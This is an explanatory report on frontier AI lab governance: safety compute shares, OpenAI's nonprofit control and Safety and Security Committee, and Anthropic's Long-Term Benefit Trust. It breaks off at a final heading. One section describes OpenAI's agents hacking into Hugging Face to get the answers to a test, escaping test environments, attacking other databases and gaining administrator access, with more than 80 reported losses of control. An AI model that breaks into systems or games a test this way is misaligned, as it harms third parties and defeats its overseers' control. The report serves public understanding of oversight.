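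The 6 per cent is a share of a total that excludes compute for serving customers. If Anthropic used half of its compute for research and development, as OpenAI roughly did in 2025, safety research would get about 3 per cent of all Anthropic's compute. Anthropic also chose the week and did the classification itself. It plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations the same kind of access as its own risk staff, so that they can check such figures.

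OpenAI's nearest comparable figure covers monitoring of current systems, not research into controlling much more capable ones. In August 2026, the company said that new safety monitoring added about 20 per cent to its compute costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This is a substantial expense. If a job takes 100 units of compute and monitoring adds 20, monitoring uses a sixth of the total.

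### Is compute the right thing to count?

Anthropic reasonably warns that its percentage does not measure its overall effort on safety, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. A researcher who designs tests for deception may need access to an unreleased model more than thousands of chips, and a company could raise its percentage by running wasteful experiments. The loss of Sutskever, Leike and their colleagues may have damaged OpenAI's safety research more than any refused request for compute.

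Still, the argument does little to excuse OpenAI. The Superalignment team asked for more compute and did not get it, which is better evidence of a shortage than any percentage. Its plan also depended on AI systems doing the work of researchers, and a team with less compute can run fewer such systems. This kind of automation has become much more realistic since 2023. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude led about 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

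*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), uses a mathematical model to compare taking extra compute for safety from customers with taking it from capabilities research. Taking compute from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capabilities research delays them, which gives safety research more time but can also make customers wait longer for better models. In the main example, shifting compute from customers to safety early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the initial risk is lower. The model assumes, but does not show, that safety compute produces knowledge that reduces the danger. The example does illustrate why timing matters, and OpenAI's wording allowed it to leave most of the compute until the end.

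### What a checkable pledge would contain

A company would need to promise a share of its current compute, including rented chips, in every quarter. A promise based on its compute at a past date covers a smaller share of the total as the company grows. The promised share could also rise as models become more capable. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes 25 per cent once models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. Under such a rule, a company could not put off devoting the compute to safety while its models kept improving, though it would have a reason to understate their scores.

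*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies measure the share by logging every job with its user, chip type and hours. Each company would convert the hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, so that a safety team's hours on old chips would count for less than hours on new ones. It would then sort the jobs into categories, publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and have an outside auditor check them. In the paper's hypothetical disclosure, 64 per cent of compute goes to capabilities research, 19 per cent to customers and only 4 per cent to research that does not advance capabilities.

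The hardest part is deciding which computing jobs count as safety research. Dean and Larsen would count anything that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also helps safety. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests instead that companies publish the results and most of the code from their safety compute. A company that used this compute for capabilities would then pay for all of the research but share the benefit with its rivals. The group would start with a minimum of about 5 per cent of compute and later raise it to perhaps 25 per cent. It acknowledges that companies might keep their best code out of these experiments, which would make the research less useful.

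Dean and Larsen also propose that each disclosure describe about 30 projects from outside capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a company had mislabelled a tenth of that compute, the chance that none of the 30 would be a mislabelled project is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. A reader would still have to recognise a mislabelled project from the company's own description. With further safeguards, Dean and Larsen think auditors could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if a company tried to cheat. If that means 6 per cent of all the company's compute, the error could exceed the safety share in their example.

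A false report would also need a penalty. Dean and Larsen suggest first putting the figures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires. Because the fines under that law are small, they would soon move the figures into financial disclosures, where misreporting carries more serious liability.

Finally, the safety team would need the authority to use its share of compute without asking permission for each project. Superalignment had to ask executives who also needed the chips for products and new models.

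## OpenAI: control by a nonprofit board

OpenAI's nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive and had no duty to make money for investors. The executives who turned down the Superalignment team's requests for compute answered to this board. OpenAI has changed its legal form twice since 2015, and a nonprofit has stayed in control each time. The board has dismissed a chief executive once, in November 2023, and he returned within five days.

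### From charity to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its founders, who included Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wanted to develop AI to benefit humanity without having to earn a return. Backers pledged $1 billion but gave only about $130 million over the following years. Nobody owned the organisation, and its directors chose their own successors.

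Donations on that scale could not pay for ever larger training runs. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit and offered investors a capped share of the profits. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in. Everything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. Investors could not elect directors. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake in the company, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

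In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a third structure, in which a public benefit corporation would run the business and the nonprofit would hold shares and fund charitable work. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, reviewed the plan with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and said it would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business (Delaware Attorney General, 2025). After they pressed OpenAI, it announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. In a letter to Bonta that month, OpenAI (2025) rejected a petition against the restructuring and said it was complying with the law.

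OpenAI completed the conversion on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the company beneath it is called OpenAI Group. The conversion removed the profit caps and left the Foundation with about 26 per cent of the company, a stake valued at about $130 billion at the time.

Whether the Foundation gained or lost money depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose, for illustration, that the investors' caps had added up to $1 trillion. If the company eventually paid out $1 trillion, the Foundation would have received nothing under the caps and would now receive $260 billion. If it paid out $3 trillion, the Foundation would have received $2 trillion under the caps and would now receive $780 billion. It would receive the same amount under either arrangement if the payout were about $1.35 trillion. The Foundation can also claim extra shares if the share price is more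 than ten times higher after fifteen years, which would narrow the gap. The old structure was worth most to the public if AI produces enormous wealth, which is the case OpenAI was founded to prepare for.

### Five days in November 2023

In November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*), but gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took over temporarily, and Brockman resigned that evening.

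Microsoft, the largest investor, had only minutes' notice. Microsoft and other investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. On Sunday night the board instead hired Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft.

On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed, and said he regretted his part in Altman's dismissal. Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

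The board's legal right to dismiss Altman was never in doubt. Investors had no vote, and no court or regulator intervened. But the board could not make the staff stay. If they had moved to Microsoft, which already supplied OpenAI's computing and had a licence to its technology, the nonprofit would have kept control of a company with hardly any employees. The directors gave up defending their decision in order to preserve the organisation.

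Employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead without Altman. That does not prove they signed for the money, since many trusted Altman and the board had given them almost no reason to change their minds.

In 2024 Toner gave some of the reasons for firing Altman, saying that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If the directors had told the staff this on the Friday, fewer might have signed the letter. The directors also acted without preparing Microsoft or the staff, or finding a lasting successor. So part of the failure was poor execution, which a better board might avoid. But Microsoft's offer would have stood even if the directors had explained themselves well, and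 a rival with money and chips could make the same offer to the staff of any AI company.

The new board commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale and published a summary in March 2024. The review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between the previous directors and Altman, not to concerns about safety. It found that the previous board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required removal. Altman rejoined the board the same month.

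Trust is hard to separate from safety here, because part-time directors learn about a model's dangers mainly from the company's executives. If directors cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them, they cannot oversee safety. The review's finding, however, rules out the popular story that the board acted because it had learned of a dangerous new model.

### The agreement with California, clause by clause

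California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in the state and could have gone to court over OpenAI's 2025 conversion, but OpenAI negotiated with him instead. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes the result as concessions that keep charitable assets in use for their intended purpose and make safety a priority. The terms are in the office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated the day before the conversion. The agreement lasts until both sides consent in writing to end it, and the Superior Court in San Francisco settles disputes. A public official can therefore take OpenAI to court for breaking its promises about its own structure, which is not true of most safety commitments.

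The Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint the directors of OpenAI Group, and it can also remove them. The agreement uses "sole" only for appointments, so other shareholders might also be able to vote a director out, but the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

These powers come with Class N shares, a special class that the Foundation holds in addition to its 26 per cent stake. While the Foundation holds them, OpenAI Group needs its written approval to change the company's mission, sell the company, issue more Class N shares or weaken the rights attached to them. The company also needs approval to create new shares that carry a vote on directors, except for some shares issued in acquisitions.

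The Foundation's own directors are the weak point in its control, because they may decide to give up the Class N shares. They must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a change of mission, a material loss of Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. That leaves enough time to go to court, but the agreement gives the attorney general no veto.

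On safety and security issues, the directors of OpenAI Group may consider only the mission, whereas the directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation must also weigh shareholders' financial interests. This protects directors who hold back a profitable model on safety or security grounds. If a shareholder sued them over the lost money, they could reply that the charter forbade them to consider shareholders' financial interests.

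Somebody has to decide what counts as a safety issue, because the company's articles of incorporation do not define the term, as Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. A launch date may look like a commercial matter until a director objects to it on safety grounds. The mission is also broad. It is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most valuable work as well as people, benefits all of humanity. A director could sincerely argue that delaying a model would harm the mission by giving a less careful rival the lead.

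The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. OpenAI created it in May 2024 with Altman as a member. That September, OpenAI made it independent of management under Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor. Under the agreement, a contract must give the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when the company's risk thresholds would allow the release. The Foundation must notify the attorney general before it materially changes this authority.

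The committee's remit covers the development of models as well as their release, but the strongest measure named in the agreement is halting a release. The agreement does not expressly mention stopping a training run or an internal test. The approval right may cover these, since a decision to run a dangerous test is an action relating to safety, but the company could argue otherwise.

The committee's chair may not sit on OpenAI Group's board but attends its meetings as an observer and receives the same information as its directors. Within a year of the conversion, at least one Foundation director besides the chair had to serve only on the Foundation's board. The others may all sit on both boards, and those who do must take annual training on their duties.

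The Foundation's board would thus largely be dismissing its own members if it used its power to dismiss the company's directors. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, considers the settlement stronger than OpenAI's earlier proposals but says of the shared directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". In San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*, other experts and advocates described the nonprofit's control as nominal and saw several ways the company could end up making the decisions. One advantage of shared directors is that they see the business from inside, whereas the directors of 2023 complained that they did not know enough about it.

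OpenAI also agreed to publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission. Its senior executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available to do so twice a year. No clause requires the Safety and Security Committee to publish its decisions, and the contract that sets out its approval right goes to the attorney general but does not have to be made public.

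### Who decides on a release

Under OpenAI's own safety framework, an internal group of staff assesses each model and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive or a delegate decides whether the model is safe enough to release, as Stokel-Walker reports. The committee can step in afterwards. However, a TechCrunch report describes the committee as having the final say (carried in Ukrainian in Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*).

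The two descriptions are compatible if the chief executive makes the first decision and the committee can overturn it. If the committee does nothing, the company can't release a model when each release needs the committee's approval, but it can when the committee has only a right to object. The phrase "effective approval right" suggests that approval is needed, but the agreement also describes the right as consistent with OpenAI's earlier practice, under which management made the decision and the committee reviewed it.

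A committee of part-time directors must learn about a danger, understand it and agree on what to do, often while a launch date approaches. Altman, who is also a director, has thousands of staff and sees the work directly. To overrule his decision to release a model, the committee would have to act against a chief executive whom almost the whole staff backed in 2023. Its members would need less courage to block a release if nothing could go out without their approval.

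### Musk's suit and the stock market

Elon Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later founded a rival, xAI. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, alleging that it had abandoned the charitable purpose he had donated to. Because donors usually cannot enforce a charity's purpose, Musk asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to make him a "relator", a private person allowed to sue on the state's behalf. Bonta refused, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025), filed in the federal court in Oakland.

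Musk's own claims went to trial in the spring of 2026, and in May the jury found that he had waited too long to sue. The judge accepted the finding, and Musk's lawyers said they would appeal. The verdict left the new structure in place but did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose, so the attorneys general remain the main check on whether it keeps to that purpose.

OpenAI has prepared to sell shares to the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that on the day of the conversion, Altman called a listing "the most likely path", given the company's need for capital. By July 2026 OpenAI had filed its initial paperwork, and Bracy cites a possible valuation of $1 trillion. OpenAI would be the first company controlled by this type of charity to go public. Bracy belongs to a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations that has asked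 the US Securities and Exchange Commission to pause the listing, or attach conditions to it, until OpenAI discloses the risks of this structure to investors.

A stock market listing would leave the Class N shares in place but change the pressures on the people who control them. At a valuation of $1 trillion, the Foundation's stake would be worth $260 billion. If halting a release cut the share price by a tenth, the Foundation would publicly lose $26 billion that it could have spent on charity. The Foundation could remove this conflict of interest by selling its stake, which it does not need to keep control.

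Going public would also let more shareholders sue over the directors' duty to balance profit and public benefit, because owning $2 million of stock would be enough to bring a case. A wealthy individual could then sue for more caution or for more profit, though on safety issues OpenAI's charter favours those seeking caution.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to a hacking test. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July.

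OpenAI at first treated the attack mainly as a security failure, but later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company says the main cause was a highly capable research model that only its staff could use, and calls the incident the most severe activity of this kind it has found from its models.

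The attack did not involve releasing a model, so the committee's clearest power, to halt a release, did not yet apply. The committee's remit includes development, so it could have insisted on better monitoring of internal tests. But it would have needed to know the monitoring was weak, and OpenAI's own staff did not notice the attack while it was happening.

On 4 August a coalition of state attorneys general (2026) wrote that OpenAI might have broken state and federal law, and asked it to preserve its records of the attack. Later that month OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Bonta also opened a formal investigation in August. He served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As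 Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

Much less is known about the committee. By early September, Kolter had not commented publicly on the attack or the other security incidents, and OpenAI had not answered when TechCrunch asked what Kolter thought of its approach to safety. Outsiders could not tell whether the committee had demanded the slowdown, approved it or only heard about it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, about six weeks after disclosing the attack. If the committee has the final say on releases, it either approved this one or let it pass. It may have had good reasons, such as new safeguards, but it gave none publicly.

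### Paul Christiano joins the committee

On 9 September 2026, Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee. While working at OpenAI, Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. He left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to tell whether a model could threaten its developers.

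In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned that a rapid acceleration in AI abilities could soon lead to an irreversible loss of control, and judged that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He put the risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three. These estimates imply that the yearly risk will rise to about 6 per cent in the second and third years, since a steady 4 per cent a year would add up to only about 11.5 per cent over three years. Christiano presents the estimates as personal beliefs and does not claim to have a precise model.

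Christiano's appointment gives the committee a member who can question OpenAI's researchers on technical details and who has publicly called for developers to slow down when necessary. He attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer, so his appointment also appears to meet the requirement for a second separate director, about seven weeks before the deadline.

However, Christiano has only one seat, and the committee can act only on what it learns. He wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee itself is hard to assess by that standard because so little of its work is public.

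### The dismissal of three safety researchers

A month later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, but that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

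The public evidence does not show who is right. A company has legitimate secrets, and a well-meaning researcher can still break a reasonable rule about sharing them. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. That could harm oversight even if the dismissals were justified. The committee depends on employees to tell it what managers leave out, and employees who have seen three colleagues lose their jobs may say less.

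The whistleblower rules in California's SB 53 may not help much, because they do not protect reports made to METR. A researcher who takes a concern to an outside evaluator like METR has weaker protection than one who takes it to a government lawyer, even though the evaluator may understand the concern best.

### California goes to court

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued both OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation, which is supposed to oversee it. The complaint relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, not on the charity law behind the 2025 agreement. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

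Bonta mainly alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped from the test environment. The complaint describes other attacks by OpenAI's agents on databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign governments' health databases. Agents also allegedly gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

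Bonta further alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. "Loss of control" could cover anything from an agent that briefly ignored an instruction to one that attacked another company, and 80 minor incidents would be less alarming than a handful like the one at Hugging Face. If OpenAI did count more than 80, though, the July attack was not an isolated event, and the Safety and Security Committee should have been asking about the others.

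Bonta also claims that OpenAI obstructed the investigation. He says it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The 2025 agreement gives his office regular meetings with senior executives and timely information about the company's operations. If the allegation is true, those meetings did not fully inform the attorney general, even after a serious attack.

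OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. Pusateri told Boone that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since the attack, including publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening safeguards and creating a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions. The company also said it had dealt constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so. Other developers do face the same technical problem, but that does not answer the allegation that OpenAI knew its monitoring was inadequate and told the public otherwise, which a court will have to decide.

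Bonta has also used the words of Christiano, an OpenAI director. To show that the danger is urgent, the complaint quotes "current and former employees" on the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", in a sentence that matches one in Christiano's statement. Directors' candid public statements about risk can therefore be used as evidence against the company they oversee, which may make their colleagues more guarded.

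California's unfair competition law allows fines of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the fine would be at most $200,000, too little to matter to OpenAI. The fine could be far larger if the court counted every customer who relied on a misleading statement. A court order could matter more than either fine, because a judge could set conditions on how OpenAI tests models before release. The Hugging Face attack happened at that stage, which is also where the committee's authority is least clear.

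## Anthropic: a trust that elects most of the board

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, is a Delaware public benefit corporation owned by its shareholders, with no nonprofit parent. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects four of its seven directors and can remove them. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and under the terms of that listing seven of its founders control the outcome of nearly all other shareholder votes.

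### The design of 2023

Anthropic created the trust to fix a weakness in the public benefit corporation. Delaware's statute lets directors weigh the public interest, but only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic argued in 2023 that this matters most when a company's conduct harms people who have no dealings with it, such as bystanders to an AI disaster, who cannot bargain or go elsewhere as customers can. The trust's job, as what the company called "a different kind of stockholder", is to keep the board attentive to such people.

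The trust elects directors through a special class of stock, Class T, which only the trust may hold and which has almost no economic value. A Yale law professor and two of the company's outside lawyers, who drafted the arrangement, explain it in a post for Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*). The stock at first let the trust elect one of five directors. That number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic said the trust would elect a majority within four years, by 2027.

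In an ordinary trust, trustees look after property for beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees neglect their duties. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a "purpose trust" and has no beneficiaries. Its trustees must use their powers to make Anthropic balance profit against the interests of the people it affects and its mission of developing advanced AI responsibly. Delaware law lets the founding document of a purpose trust name who may enforce it, and this trust's document names Anthropic and groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. These stockholders can sue if they think the trustees have exceeded the trust's purpose. The members of the public whom the trustees are supposed to protect have no comparable right if the trustees are too timid. Morley and colleagues mention no public official with a role like that of California's attorney general at OpenAI.

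Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. They can request any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose, though the company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidential data.

The most disputed provision lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Normally, the trustees must agree to any important change, along with the stockholders or, in the early years, the directors. Anthropic called the provision a "failsafe" for an untested design, and made the required supermajority grow as the trust gained power. Neither the company's statement nor the lawyers' account gives the percentages.

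### The structure at the stock listing

In September 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve special voting rights for the founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The company published the result on 26 October in its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which sets out five classes of common stock.

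| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company belonging to seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
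| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |

General votes include shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. The trust's share carries no vote on these matters, and the founders' share carries no vote on the trust's four seats. Selling more Class A stock does not reduce the founders' 50.1 per cent.

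Lichtenberg (2026) reports in Fortune, in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, that the founders also hold about 240 million shares of Class A stock each. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5 per cent of the company, into a charitable fund, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. Each founder therefore owns about 1.4 per cent, and the seven together own about 10 per cent. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected before the listing, each stake would be worth about $21 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which would leave each with about $4 billion, but they would keep their control. Dina (2026) reports, in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, that Mann, an eighth co-founder, is not a member of the voting group.

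Employees have a smaller role. A board committee can put some of the trust's choices to a vote of the staff, who vote with their Class E shares. This gives people inside the company a way to resist the trustees, which they did not have in the 2023 design.

Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some of the usual rules. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominations and corporate governance committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article published by KSL. She also chairs the board and is the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

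### The trust against the chief executive

Suppose the trustees believe a new model is too dangerous to release, but Dario Amodei intends to release it anyway. The trustees cannot order him to stop, because the trust has no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, from the newsletter Popular AI (2026), points out that Anthropic states this in its prospectus. The trustees can, however, put their case to the four directors they elected and replace any who refuse to act. Four directors can outvote the other three, so they could instruct Amodei to hold the model back, or dismiss him.

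The trust would therefore win, but only if all four seats are filled and all four directors vote together. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, found that the charter in force before the listing let the chief executive break a tied board vote if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. Jay Kreps, one of the trust's directors, resigned in May, and the trustees had not named a replacement by 7 October. For about five months, the board had three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. If the two groups had disagreed about delaying a model, Amodei could have decided the matter. A conflict of interest would have prevented him from breaking a tie on his own dismissal, but a tied motion fails, so he would have kept his job.

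Anthropic rewrote its charter for the listing, so the tie-break rule may have changed. An empty seat would still cost the trust its majority.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from a close reading of the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them (Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). In 2023, OpenAI's staff reversed the board's decision to fire Sam Altman by threatening to leave, without any formal vote. Anthropic's staff could make the same threat, and they also have a vote on some matters. They are likely to own stock that would lose value if the company withheld a profitable model. If they supported Amodei as strongly as OpenAI's staff supported Altman, the trustees would probably have to give way unless they could persuade the staff that the model really was dangerous.

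### Shareholders against the trust

Investors who wanted a more commercial board could not get one by voting. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that Class A holders will usually be unable to change the result of a shareholder vote. Even if they all voted the same way, they would have 49.9 per cent of the general votes and no vote on the four directors the trust elects.

The other way shareholders could act against the trust is by supermajority vote, but loops found nothing in the pre-listing charter that let them override it. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent, so any power to dissolve the trust without its consent must come from the trust agreement, which was not public.

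If the founders' full 50.1 per cent share counts towards the supermajority and the threshold is 75 per cent, outside investors could not reach it alone. The founders would need another 24.9 of the remaining 49.9 points, or half of the Class A votes, some of which they hold themselves. With a threshold of 85 per cent, they would need 34.9 points, or 70 per cent of the Class A votes. On these assumptions, the founders can protect the trust from investors, and could abolish it if enough investors joined them. The true thresholds may differ, and the trust agreement may count each class separately.

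Investors gain influence when a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the founders' share, because those votes are then split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. If Class A holders divide 60 to 40, the founders' 50.1 per cent divides 60 to 40 too, and the ordinary shareholders decide the result. Seven founders voting yes or no would always produce a majority unless someone abstained, but six could split three to three.

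Since the listing, shareholders with $2 million of stock have also been able to sue over how the directors balance profit and public benefit, but the business judgment rule makes these suits hard to win.

### Founders against the trust after some of them leave

Delaware law generally requires both the board and the shareholders to approve a merger or a change to the charter. As long as the founders' share exists, the trust's directors and the founders can therefore each block such a change, the directors by refusing to propose it and the founders by voting it down.

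The founders' share keeps all its votes as founders depart, and lapses only when fewer than three of the seven have remained in the group for 90 days. If three remained and each had an equal say, two of them, possibly Dario and Daniela Amodei, could control 50.1 per cent of the general votes. The trust would still have its four directors, so the balance between the two sides would not change, but there would be far fewer people on the founders' side.

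If the share lapsed, Class A holders would elect the three directors whom the founders had chosen until then. The board would also split into three groups of similar size, with one group elected each year for a three-year term. Companies once used such staggered boards to slow hostile takeovers, because a buyer could not replace the whole board at one meeting. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trustees would keep electing a majority, with no founders' votes to oppose them. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point.

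The prospectus also allows for the possibility that the trust's share disappears or passes to someone not committed to the mission. The directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but these only require them to weigh the mission alongside profit. No independent body would be choosing directors who took the mission seriously.

### What the trustees have done so far

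The trust's main recorded acts are its board appointments. In April 2026 it named Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. It had also elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and, as loops infers by elimination, Chris Liddell, a former White House official under President Trump. With Kreps, trust appointees held four of the seven seats, about a year before the deadline set in 2023. Kreps's resignation ended that majority within weeks. Narasimhan and Liddell, both elected by the trust, make up the board's safety and risk committee.

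Of the first five trustees, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remained in October 2026. Paul Christiano, one of those who left, now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health organisation. The other current trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October.

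The fifth seat became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). Trustees may not hold equity in Anthropic, a rule meant to keep their judgment independent, but the company can still offer them executive jobs later. A trustee who hopes for such a job has a reason to avoid conflict with management, though Cuéllar's move does not show that he was lenient as a trustee.

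Anthropic must tell the trust in advance about certain major actions, and loops gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. The safety framework Anthropic adopted in 2024 also required notice before some launches. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the framework decided whether a model's safeguards were adequate, and had to share their decision with the board and the trust before going ahead. Notice gives the trustees time to object through their directors, but not a vote.

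The trust reportedly also had a part in Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to release Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected organisations. That would fit Anthropic's description of the trustees as advisers to the board and the company's leaders on the benefits and risks of AI. It is not evidence that the trustees could have imposed the limit if Amodei had opposed it.

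When Bernanke joined in July, Anthropic (2026) called the trust "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". That check is indirect for any particular release, because the trustees would have to work through directors and replace them if they refused, perhaps only days before a launch. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had seen no explicit requirement that the board, let alone the trust, make the final decision on a dangerous model. OpenAI's committee has a written power to halt a release, though nobody outside the company knows how the committee uses it.

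### What outsiders cannot check

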